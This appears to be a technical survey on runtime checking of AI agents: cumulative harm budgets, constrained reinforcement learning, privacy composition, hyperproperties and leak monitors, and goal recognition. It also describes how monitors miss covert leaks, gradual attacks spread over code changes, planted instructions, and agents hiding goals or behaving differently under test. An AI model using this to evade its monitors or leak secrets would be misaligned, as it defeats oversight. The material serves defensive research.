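A limit on harm claims that some quantity is at most $v$. The quantity should be co-safe, meaning that whenever such a claim is false, a finite trace is enough to refute it. A sum of non-negative costs is co-safe because the running total never falls. "The total is at most \$10" is therefore a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and a checker can enforce it by refusing actions. But no finite trace violates "at most one error per hundred actions on average over an endless run", because even after a thousand errors in a row, a long enough stretch of faultless work could bring the average back down. A designer can instead require at most one error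 in any hundred consecutive actions, which is stricter but enforceable.

### Limits on average and limits in every run

Reinforcement learning usually limits the average. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process in which each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

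Suppose an agent spends nothing in half of its runs and \$20 in the other half. It spends \$10 on average, so it meets an average limit of $d = 10$, but half of its runs exceed \$10. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes its own constraint as "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d".

Castellano and colleagues show why keeping count matters, using an agent with two actions. "Left" earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, and "right" ends the run. If no run may cause more than five units of damage, the best policy is to go left five times and then right, which requires counting the lefts. The state stays the same until the run ends, so a policy that depends only on the state can't switch from left to right after five steps. The only safe policy of this kind always goes right and earns nothing.

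If the limit is an average of five units of damage per run, the agent doesn't need to keep count. It can go left with probability 5/6 each time and earn five units on average, the same as the policy that counts. But the damage varies widely between runs. The agent causes no damage in one run out of six, and more than five units in $(5/6)^6 \approx 33\%$ of runs.

Limits on average cost remain popular partly because they are easy to train with. The designer subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight until the average meets the limit. A limit that every run must meet is also stricter, and Wachi and colleagues note that it usually lowers the reward. It may be impossible to meet if every useful action has some small chance of a large cost.

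Another option is to limit the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by limiting the average of a total computed for each run. In a run with $T+1$ states, each unsafe state adds $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to the total and each safe one subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$. If the average total is at most zero, the agent visits at most $\delta$ unsafe states per run on average, so by Boole's inequality the probability of visiting any is at most $\delta$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, an agent that enters a danger zone in 0.5% of runs and stays there for 100 steps visits 0.5 unsafe states per run on average, so it fails the test for $\delta = 1\%$ even though its actual risk is 0.5%.

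### Training with the remaining budget

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) train agents to stay within a limit in every run by adding the remaining budget to the state. They also replace the task's ordinary cost with a penalty $n$ at every step once the budget is negative. If $n$ were infinite, any optimal policy with a finite expected cost would stay within the budget with probability one. Training uses a finite $n$, and they prove that the optimal value approaches that of the infinite case as $n$ grows.

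These changes affect only the environment, so existing learning algorithms can run on it almost unmodified. Sootla and colleagues compared the method with algorithms that limit the average penalty, using simulated tasks in which a robot receives a penalty for being in or near a forbidden region.

| Task | Budget | Methods that limit the average | Sauté |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 30 | Some runs over budget | All test runs within budget |
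| Balancing a double pendulum | 40 | Average met, but costs varied widely | Best overall performance |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | Safe on average only | Within budget |
| Driving to a goal (Safety Gym) | 20 | Regular violations, better average task performance | A few runs over budget |

In a few of the driving runs, the Sauté agent stayed safe by sacrificing task performance. The last row also shows that the guarantee for an infinite penalty does not fully hold for trained networks. Even a policy with no violations in 100 test runs could have a true violation rate of about 3%.

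Removing the budget from the state while keeping the penalty made the agent overcautious on the double pendulum, where it left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. The same change barely reduced performance on the pendulum swing-up, because every run started from nearly the same position and had used about the same amount of budget at any given time. Including the budget in the state therefore helps most when runs differ in how much they have already used.

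Because the budget is a starting value, a designer can change it after training. When tested on budgets of 40 and 80, policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well as policies trained for those budgets, except that some runs went over. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably.

Sootla and colleagues state that their method does not prevent violations during training, when the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. A checker that tracks the remaining budget could block actions that would exceed it, if it had data beforehand on how much of the budget each action would use. They did not test several budgets at once.

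### Privacy loss

Privacy research has the most developed theory of how small harms combine. *Differential privacy* limits what the answers to queries about a database can reveal about one person, usually by adding random noise. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of answers,

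$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.105.

The simplest way to bound the privacy loss from $k$ queries is to add up their individual losses. As *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) explains, $k$ procedures that are each $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private are together $(k\varepsilon, k\delta)$-private. One hundred queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give a total of 10, which guarantees very little because it allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000.

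Simple addition assumes that every answer points as strongly as possible towards the same conclusion. Usually some answers point the other way and partly cancel the rest. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this to prove the *advanced composition theorem*, according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). In the form that *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives, the queries together are $(\varepsilon', k\delta + \delta')$-private, where

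$$\varepsilon' = \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')}\;\varepsilon + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1).$$

The designer chooses the slack $\delta'$, which is roughly the probability that the loss exceeds $\varepsilon'$. With $\delta' = 0.00001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two methods give these totals:

| Queries | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

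Both bounds are valid, so a checker can use whichever is lower. For up to 28 queries, that is simple addition. Under a total limit of 10, advanced composition allows 241 of the same queries instead of the 100 allowed by simple addition.

If the queries have different values $\varepsilon_i$, all fixed in advance, the checker can apply a formula from *Adaptive Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021). The checker must store two running sums, one of $\varepsilon_i^2$ and one of $\varepsilon_i(e^{\varepsilon_i}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon_i}+1)$. The formula also gives a slightly tighter bound, about 5.30 for the 100 queries. None of these results apply to the ordinary emails and documents an agent sends, because those contain no such noise.

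### Harms that exceed the sum of their parts

Disclosures without noise can instead do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, as with the patient's birth date, postcode and sex. If a checker counted a fixed amount of harm for each item, the amounts would have to be high enough for the three to exceed the limit, and they would apply whatever else the agent disclosed. More generally, let $H(\tau)$ be the harm done by the trace $\tau$. By the same argument as for sums, if $H$ never decreases, a checker can enforce $H \le B$ exactly by permitting an action $a$ when $H(\tau a) \le B$. But the checker then has to store enough to compute $H(\tau a)$, which here means the items already disclosed.

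The risk of a sequence can also exceed the sum of the risks assigned to its steps. Suppose a checker measures the risk of each payment by its *value at risk* at the 95% level, the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 95% of the time. A payment with a 4% chance of losing \$100 has a value at risk of zero. Two independent payments of this kind lose at least \$100 with probability $1 - 0.96^2 = 7.8\%$, so their joint value at risk is \$100, although their separate values add up to zero.

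Mohammadi and Bindschaedler studied such charges in a simulation. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to \$50,000, and their company would tolerate a total loss of \$250,000 in a trading day. A warning about rising prices led many of the agents to buy at once. Each order was within its agent's limits, but the total loss exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the tolerance. A shared budget that charged each order 52% of its price, the 95th percentile of the unrecoverable loss, kept the total loss within the tolerance in all 300 runs.

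These results depend on accurate charges. When the company could recover only 25% of each order's value during the rush instead of the usual 75%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the recorded charges stayed within the budget. When the charges were halved, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Charges that were too high only blocked useful orders, an error that an operator is more likely to notice.

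The simulation assumes that many agents react to the same event in the same way. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded AgentDojo runs in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered an instruction took the same external action. Adding up the agents' risks as if they were independent would therefore be a poor approximation.

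### Setting and resetting the budget

The right budget may differ from the loss a company can tolerate. In the purchasing simulation, setting the budget equal to the tolerance kept losses to about half the tolerance, because the charges were conservatively high. Halving the budget still let 93% of routine orders through. Doubling the original budget pushed losses above the tolerance in up to 33% of runs.

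A budget that never resets eventually blocks every action that counts against it, but one that resets too often lets harm continue at a steady pace. In the same simulation, an attacker who spread purchases over three budget periods got 72% of them through. If a limit of five emails per hour resets on the hour, an agent can send five at 9:59 and five more at 10:00. Checking each new email against the stored times of the last five prevents this.

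*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) compares three ways of carrying a risk score from one round of an agent's work to the next. The score can reset each round, fade gradually, or stop fading once the system has confirmed certain signs of danger. In the third method, a high score alone does not stop the fading.

A budget also stops being a real limit if the agent can raise it by continuing to ask. *RATION* (2026) adds up quantities over an agent's tool calls and blocks any call that would break an explicit limit. For softer thresholds on the agent's behaviour, it holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then multiplies the threshold by 1.5. After six interventions the threshold is more than 11 times its original value, so it works as a reminder rather than a limit on the total. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead let a separate authority approve a capped number of exceptions. These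 count against a separate account and leave the agent's ordinary budget unchanged.

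## Harms that no single run reveals

A checker can enforce a budget because the trace shows everything the agent has spent. Some harms don't show up in the trace. Suppose an assistant knows a secret, such as whether its company is about to be sold, and greets visitors with "Hello" if the answer is yes and "Hi" if it is no. Both greetings look harmless, but a visitor who knows how the assistant chooses between them learns the secret from one word.

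Compare three assistants, writing each run as the bit followed by the greeting:

| Assistant | Possible runs | Leaks the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "Hi" | 0 Hi, 1 Hi | no |
| Tosses a coin | 0 Hi, 0 Hello, 1 Hi, 1 Hello | no |
| Chooses by the bit | 0 Hi, 1 Hello | yes |

Suppose some set $P$ of permitted runs expressed "no leak". The coin-tossing assistant is acceptable, so $P$ must contain all four of its runs. But these include both runs of the leaky assistant, so $P$ would permit that assistant too. Therefore no sequence property can express "no leak", even if it takes the whole run into account. Schneider makes the same argument about information flow in general and credits the proof to McLean. The set of all possible sequences leaks nothing, because no value in it depends on any other, but some of its subsets leak.

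### Requirements on sets of runs

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider define a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of traces. Each member is the set of all possible runs of one permitted system. A sequence property $P$ corresponds to the hyperproperty that consists of all subsets of $P$.

They extend safety and liveness by replacing the finite trace in each definition with a finite set of finite traces:

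- $H$ is *hypersafety* if every system that violates it has a finite set of prefixes that no system in $H$ could produce.
- $H$ is *k-safety* if, in addition, such a set never needs more than $k$ traces.
- $H$ is *hyperliveness* if every finite set of finite traces can be extended to a system in $H$.

| Requirement | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never send after reading | 1-safety | One trace shows a violation. |
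| The same public inputs always give the same public outputs | 2-safety | Two traces show a violation. |
| The system's runs never output all $k$ shares of a secret between them | k-safety | It may take $k$ traces, one for each share. |
| The average response time over all runs is at most one second | hyperliveness | Enough fast runs can repair any average. |

In the last row, a run with a response time of 1.5 seconds is acceptable if the only other run takes 0.5 seconds, but not if the other run takes one second. A limit on the average within each run would be an ordinary sequence property.

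Goguen and Meseguer introduced *noninterference* in 1982. It requires that deleting the commands of users with access to secrets never changes what other users observe. If a system is deterministic and accepts any input, two runs, one with those commands and one without, are enough to show a violation. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) uses the form in the second row of the table.

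The coin-tossing assistant violates that form because its greeting varies even when the public inputs are the same. It does satisfy *generalized noninterference*, which requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. The leaky assistant fails this requirement because "0 Hi" and "1 Hello" are possible runs but "1 Hi" is not. Adding the missing runs would repair any such failure, so generalized noninterference is a hyperliveness property.

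### Two copies side by side

*Self-composition* turns a requirement on two runs into a sequence property. We run two copies of the system side by side and treat each pair of simultaneous actions as one action. For the greeting, the new rule is "the two copies never greet differently". The leaky assistant gives these results:

| Bits in the two copies | Greetings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (Hi, Hi) | permitted |
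| 0 and 1 | (Hi, Hello) | forbidden |
| 1 and 0 | (Hello, Hi) | forbidden |
| 1 and 1 | (Hello, Hello) | permitted |

The action (Hi, Hello) completes a bad prefix, which a two-state automaton can detect. If visitors also type messages, the automaton needs a third state to record that the messages have differed, because the greetings are then allowed to differ too.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system satisfies any $k$-safety requirement exactly when $k$ copies of it, run together, satisfy a corresponding safety property. But $k$ copies of a system with $n$ states can have $n^k$ states, so two copies of a 1,000-state system can have a million.

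The copies must also line up. If one assistant searches the web before greeting and the other does not, their greetings come at different steps. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* therefore aligns runs by their public events and allows any number of secret events in between.

*HyperLTL*, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced, adds names for runs to temporal logic. If "in" stands for a run's public inputs and "out" for its public outputs, the two-run rule can take this form:

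$$\forall x\,\forall y.\ \big(\mathrm{out}_x = \mathrm{out}_y\big)\ \mathbf{W}\ \big(\mathrm{in}_x \neq \mathrm{in}_y\big).$$

For any two runs $x$ and $y$, the outputs must agree at every step until the inputs differ, if they ever do. Other formulas combine "for all" with "there exists". For example, every run of a messaging app must look from outside like some run with an empty address book.

### Comparing runs that have happened

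A monitor can check such formulas against the runs it has recorded. To check the two-run rule without knowing the secret, it could store the first greeting given to each public input and raise an alarm if the same input later gets a different greeting.

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes algorithms for checking properties that relate multiple runs, and ways to save memory. If every run must have the same output whatever the input, the monitor needs to keep only one run as a reference, but if outputs may depend on inputs, it has to store an output for each input seen. The method discards a run when another stored run constrains future runs at least as much.

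Comparing runs can refute a "for all runs" requirement but never confirm it, unless the requirement is trivial. For example, if the secret bit has been 0 in every run so far, the leaky assistant has always said "Hi", and the log shows no leak. If the number of runs is unlimited, the monitor usually can't confirm or refute a requirement of the form "for every run there exists another", because a missing run may still appear.

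*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that constructs the missing runs. Suppose a visitor must never be able to rule out that the bit is 0. After the run "1 Hello", a monitor that only observes has to wait for a possible "0 Hello". If the designer supplies a list of everything the assistant might say when the bit is 0, and "Hello" is not on it, the monitor can report a violation immediately. Missing entries can cause false alarms, while extra entries can only hide violations. Such a list would be hard to write for a language model, which can phrase a greeting in countless ways.

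Blocking an output can leak information. If the checker suppresses every "Hello", a visitor who hears nothing learns that the bit is 1. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem and presents enforcers that replace outputs instead of halting the system. An enforcer takes over once the recorded sessions would otherwise form a doomed prefix. For a fixed number of parallel sessions, it solves a game in advance, though translating the formula into a game can take doubly exponential time. For sessions that arrive one after another without limit, enforcement is undecidable in general, but the paper gives an algorithm for safety requirements.

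Such an enforcer could let the first greeting through and repeat it to every later visitor. Every session then has the same greeting, so the requirement holds. The first visitor, who knows how the assistant chooses, still learns the bit. Coenen and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definition, which covers only the sessions that occur under one sequence of inputs. Choosing a fixed greeting in advance avoids the leak.

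### Running the agent again

A checker that can restart the assistant can flip the secret bit, keep everything else the same, and compare the greetings. Xu tested how much this helps when the monitor is a language model in *The Oversight Gap* (2026). The monitor saw an assistant answer a customer's question about a personal detail, such as an address, and had to decide whether the answer came from another customer's record. Xu flipped a fair coin to decide which customer had which of two plausible values, so the answer itself contained no clue. For the rerun, Xu changed the other customer's data.

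| What the monitor received | Accuracy without a comparison rule | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

Guessing gives 50%. The last row covers six models, and the other rows cover nine. In the top right cell, the monitor had to predict the second run. Its predicted value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. When it was wrong, it had usually repeated the value it had already seen.

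Some leaks do show in one run. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of clean and leaky runs. Counting both kinds equally, a monitor that sees one run has an accuracy of at most

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ give to any set of runs. For the leaky and coin-tossing assistants, with both bits equally likely, TV is 1/2 if the monitor sees the bit. The limit is then 75%, which the monitor reaches by flagging "0 Hi" and "1 Hello". It catches every leaky run but also flags half of the harmless assistant's runs.

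*Local Allow, Global Deny* proves that false alarms of this kind are unavoidable. Any single run, taken as a whole system, satisfies the two-run rule, so a monitor that sees only one run and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation. The paper's example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers 10 o'clock if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and 11 if it is a confidential interview. When nine language models judged these runs one action at a time, eight never blocked an action, and the ninth did so in three of 30 trials. Given both runs, eight models detected the leak in all 30 trials, and one detected it in 17.

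That assistant was built to leak. In an audit of a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers changed only the hidden reason and found no leak in 80 trials, so the leak rate is below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had found a leak, but that result came from a program that counted a word in the replies, and the times offered were identical.

Deciding what to compare between runs is generally difficult. A monitor that compared only appointment times, for example, would miss a difference between "Hi" and "Hello". When Xu's monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because wording varies between runs.

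Randomness also increases the number of reruns needed. If the assistant says "Hello" half the time for one bit and 60% of the time for the other, detecting the difference reliably takes on the order of 100 reruns for each bit. If the rates are 50% and 51%, it takes on the order of 10,000. *PACE* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as its standard but does not claim to guarantee it. Rerunning an agent also requires a copy of its environment, so that it does not send the same email 100 times. Xu warns that even then, a system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

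### A stricter rule for each run

Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow instead enforce a stricter rule on single runs. A sequence property $Q$ is strict enough for a hyperproperty $H$ if every set of traces within $Q$ belongs to $H$. For the greeting, "always say Hi" and "always say Hello" are both strict enough. Each permits some runs that the other forbids, and the same is true of the bans on reading and sending.

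A checker that can only stop the assistant must block all greetings to enforce either greeting rule, because otherwise silence can leak the bit. To allow greetings without this leak, a checker has to be able to replace "Hello" with "Hi". Some definitions, including one that Clarkson and Schneider formalise, deliberately ignore leaks through stopping.

Labels that follow sensitive data from file to file, like those in *Tether*, may not catch the leak, because the secret only influences which greeting is chosen and neither greeting is copied from it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* explains that a monitor could also track such influences, but would then reject nearly every disclosure after the agent had read unauthorised information. The paper instead proposes generating each message from authorised data alone. The scheduling assistant would write its offer from a table of free and busy times, without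 the reasons. This removes the leak, but it requires an extra execution and prevents the assistant from doing anything useful with the reasons.

### Parts spread over several agents

Three hospital agents may each answer one outside request, with one disclosing a patient's birth date, another the postcode and the third the sex. Each disclosure is permitted on its own, but together they could identify the patient.

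How the requirement is classified depends on what counts as one run. If each agent's log is a separate trace, no single trace breaks the rule, and the requirement is 3-safety, like the ban on releasing all the shares of a secret. If a program merges the logs, the requirement becomes the ordinary sequence property from earlier, which a monitor can enforce with three bits of memory. Clarkson and Schneider likewise observe that a requirement on several systems can be written as a requirement on a single system that combines them.

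These works give no rule for when merging logs is enough, but the examples suggest that it is enough when the harm depends only on what the agents did, and not on what they would have done otherwise. The patient becomes identifiable only once all three items are disclosed, so a checker that reads the merged log can refuse the last disclosure. The greeting leaks the bit because the assistant would have said something else if the bit had been different. The merged log includes that other run only if it happened to take place, so "no leak" remains a hyperproperty.

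A set of separate traces can hide a harm that the merged log shows. If two agents each refund the same order, and each trace is just "refund", the set has one member, just as it would after one refund, but the merged log contains "refund, refund".

The merged log must use the same identifier for a given patient or order across all agents. It must also reliably record the sequence of events if the rule depends on it, as when one agent reads a file and another sends a message. If the log omits communication between the agents, the checker can't determine whether information from the file reached the sender, and a sound rule would have to stop every agent from sending. Agents that belong to different companies may have no common log.

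Tests on one agent show the value of tracking total disclosure. *Local Allow, Global Deny* gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose overall. The model exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard and in 20 of 60 with a guard that checked each action against the task's purpose. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure prevented every violation and blocked none of the 60 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

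A monitor with a long log can still miss an attack if it doesn't connect the entries. Xu reports a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland of attacks that an agent spreads over several proposed changes to a codebase. A monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes did better than monitors that just had more of the history. Adding it to a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

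## Inferring an agent's goal from part of its actions

One way to connect the entries in a log is to work out which goal they could all serve. A monitor records what an agent has done and detects when it has broken a rule. *Plan recognition* uses the actions so far to estimate what the agent is trying to do and which steps may come next. Researchers call the problem *goal recognition* when only the final aim matters. A good estimate could warn of a harm even if every action so far is harmless and breaks no rule.

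### From plan libraries to planners

Kautz and Allen published a general theory of plan recognition in 1986. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) illustrates it with a small *plan library*, a list of activities and their steps.

| Activity | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hiking | go to the woods |
| Hunting | get a gun, go to the woods |
| Robbing a bank | get a gun, go to a bank |
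| Cashing a cheque | go to a bank |

Suppose an observer sees someone get a gun. If the library is complete, that person is either going hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to a bank, they could be robbing it, or they could be going hunting and stopping to cash a cheque. Kautz's method selects the explanation with the fewest separate activities, which is the robbery. If the observer already knows that nobody is robbing the bank, the method selects hunting and cashing a cheque.

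Kautz acknowledges that a probabilistic method has a major advantage here because it can account for some plans being more common than others. If armed hunters visit banks more often than robbers do, the simpler explanation, robbery, is usually wrong.

A plan library also requires someone to write down every way of reaching each goal. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a *planner*, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The designer describes what each action requires and changes, and lists the possible goals. A goal fits the observations if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the order they were observed.

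This test is too strict for an agent that wastes a step. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's later examples, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals by an indirect route. Its path doesn't fit a shortest route to any of the goals, so the 2009 method would reject all six, including the one the agent reaches.

### The cost-difference formula

Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gives each goal a probability instead. Let $O$ be the observed actions. For each possible goal $G$, the method takes these steps:

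1. Find $c(G,O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that contains the observed actions in order.
2. Find $c(G,\bar O)$, the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that does not.
3. Compute the difference $\Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O)$.
4. Turn the difference into a likelihood with a logistic function:
$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$
5. Apply Bayes' rule, using the probability $P(G)$ that the goal had before any observation (its *prior*):
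$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent is assumed to prefer cheap plans. The planner runs twice for each goal.

Suppose an office agent exports the company's customer list to a file. The table uses made-up costs of one unit per action, with $\beta = 1$ and equal priors.

| Possible goal | Cheapest plan with the export | Cheapest plan without it | $\Delta$ | Likelihood | Probability |
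|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the list to an outside account | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Report the number of customers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Find one customer's phone number | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 8% |

Exporting the list saves two steps for an agent that wants to send the list outside and wastes two for an agent that needs a single phone number. Because the priors are equal, each goal's probability is its likelihood divided by 1.5, the sum of the three likelihoods. The first goal's probability stays below two thirds however large $\beta$ is, because the second goal's likelihood is always one half.

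The 2010 method can distinguish goals that the 2009 method could not, because it compares plans that include the observed actions with plans that lack them. Suppose an agent that cannot move diagonally starts by stepping up. One goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. All three goals have a shortest route that starts with a step up, so the 2009 method treats them alike. But a shortest route to either side goal could also start with a sideways step, while a shortest route to the goal directly above must start with a step up. The 2010 method therefore gives the goal directly above the highest probability.

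The formula depends only on the optimal plan of each kind, not on how many such plans there are. If a goal has four optimal plans and one of them contains the observed action, the likelihood should be about 25%, but the formula gives 50%. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation.

### Rare goals

Equal priors make sense for the customer list only if a third of agents in this position intend to send it outside. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000 and the other two goals are equally common, the same export raises the probability of the harmful goal from 0.1% to about 0.3%, rather than to 59%.

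Stronger evidence also has a limited effect on a rare goal. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the agent has the harmful goal, divided by its probability if the agent does not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a ratio of 20, the result is

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 20 = \frac{20}{999}, \qquad \text{a probability of } \frac{20}{1019} \approx 2\%.$$

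For example, a recogniser that flags 80% of harmful runs and 4% of harmless ones is 20 times as likely to flag a harmful run as a harmless one. If 1,000 out of a million runs are harmful, it raises 800 correct alarms and 39,960 false ones.

Several pieces of evidence can overcome a low prior. Two independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 20 each raise the probability to 29%, and three raise it to 89%. But the steps of a single plan are rarely independent. An agent that has just exported a list will probably open the file next, whatever its goal, so seeing it open the file adds little evidence about that goal.

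Even if only 2% of flagged runs are harmful, having a person review every alarm is worthwhile when preventing the harm is worth more than the effort of about 51 reviews. Blocking every flagged run would be harder to justify, because it would stop about 50 harmless runs for each harmful one.

### How late recognition can come

Sometimes the actions so far fit two goals equally well, and no recogniser can separate them without further evidence. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure how long this can last. Their *worst-case distinctiveness* is the length of the longest prefix that belongs to cheapest plans for two different goals:

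$$\mathrm{wcd} = \max\{|\pi| : \pi \text{ is a prefix of a cheapest plan for } G \text{ and of one for } G' \neq G\}.$$

In one example, an airport hall has one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead on a shortest route to either gate before they have to turn. The worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps a passenger can take without revealing their gate, is therefore 4. After more than four steps, a passenger's path can be part of a shortest route to at most one gate.

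To compute this number, Keren and colleagues have a planner control two imaginary agents, each with a different goal. Steps the agents take together score slightly better than steps they take separately, but not by enough to make a detour worthwhile. The agents therefore separate at the last point where both can still follow an optimal plan for their own goals. With more than two goals, the method compares each pair.

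*Goal recognition design* changes the environment so that agents reveal their goals earlier. In the airport, one barrier in front of the entrance forces passengers to turn left or right immediately. This reduces the worst-case distinctiveness from 4 to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

Keren and colleagues do not discuss agents that use tools, but the measure applies to them too. Suppose an agent can reach one of two goals:

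- *Report to the manager:* read the file, compress it, send it to the manager.
- *Leak the file:* read the file, compress it, send it to an outside address.

The plans share their first two actions, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 2, and the first action that separates them is the leak itself. Better inference from the same actions can't give an earlier warning. A designer could make the file-reading tool also require the recipient's address, so that the plans differ from the first action onward. The checker would then have to keep that address in its monitor state and block any attempt to send the file elsewhere.

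Recognizing the goal early also matters when harm becomes unavoidable before it happens. If a harmful goal can be distinguished from harmless ones only once the harm is unavoidable, the warning comes too late to prevent it.

### Where the assumptions fail

The airport result assumes that passengers take a shortest route and that observers see every step. Keren and colleagues relax both assumptions in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (2019). If passengers may waste up to two steps, the worst-case distinctiveness rises from 4 to 6. The single barrier then makes no difference, and it takes three barriers to reduce the distinctiveness to 0. If some parts of the hall have no sensors, even a passenger on a shortest route can take one step past the single barrier before observers know which way they turned, but an extra sensor solves this.

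Ramírez and Geffner's formula tolerates wasted steps and missing observations better, but it handles serious mistakes badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) points out that recognition by planning assumes every goal is still reachable, so it cannot account for irreversible failures. Suppose an agent accidentally deletes the only copy of a report it was supposed to send. No plan that includes the deletion ends with the report being sent, so the formula gives that goal zero probability.

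The list of goals must also be complete. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even if the true goal is missing. If the office agent exported the customer list to make a backup, the probability of a leak in the table above would still be 59%. Adding an "other" goal is not an easy fix, because the planner can't compute the cost of reaching an unspecified goal.

Some recent work avoids a fixed list of goals by having models describe the goal in words. In *Small Models, Big Results* (2025), small language models describe a user's intent from a record of the user's actions and screens. *Act2Intention* (2026), a benchmark based on phone use, includes intentions as specific as ordering an iced coffee drink without ice through a particular app. One phone session can contain several intentions in a row, so a recogniser also has to decide which actions belong together, as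 with Kautz's hunter, whose two separate errands look like one robbery. A written description also doesn't provide the prior and likelihood that a checker would need to estimate the probability of a harmful goal.

A planner needs an exact description of what every action does, which would be hard to write for an agent that browses the web. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) has a language model estimate how likely each action is. It uses *Bayesian inverse planning*, which infers an agent's goals and beliefs together. If $g$ is a goal and $b_t$ the agent's belief at step $t$, each hypothesis gains weight in proportion to

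$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid g, b_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy under that hypothesis. Including beliefs can prevent some errors. An agent that opens a confidential folder may be looking for secrets, or it may believe that the public price list is there. *AutoToM* (2025) automates another part of the work by proposing and adjusting the model of how goals and beliefs lead to actions.

Keren and colleagues calculate limits for agents that waste steps. These limits also apply to an agent that hides its goal by starting along a shortest route to another goal, but only if the detour wastes no more steps than the calculation allows.

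### Accuracy on planning benchmarks

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem, giving every possible goal the same prior probability. One simulates a hacker who attacks up to three servers in different ways. The method received a random 10% of the hacker's actions, about two out of 18. The true goal was always among those ranked most likely, and on average 1.8 of the 15 possible goals tied for first place. With half the actions, the method always ranked the true goal first, with no ties.

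This is an easier problem than detecting a hacker. All the possible goals were attacks, so the method only had to work out which attack was under way, not whether there was one. The simulated hacker also always followed an optimal plan.

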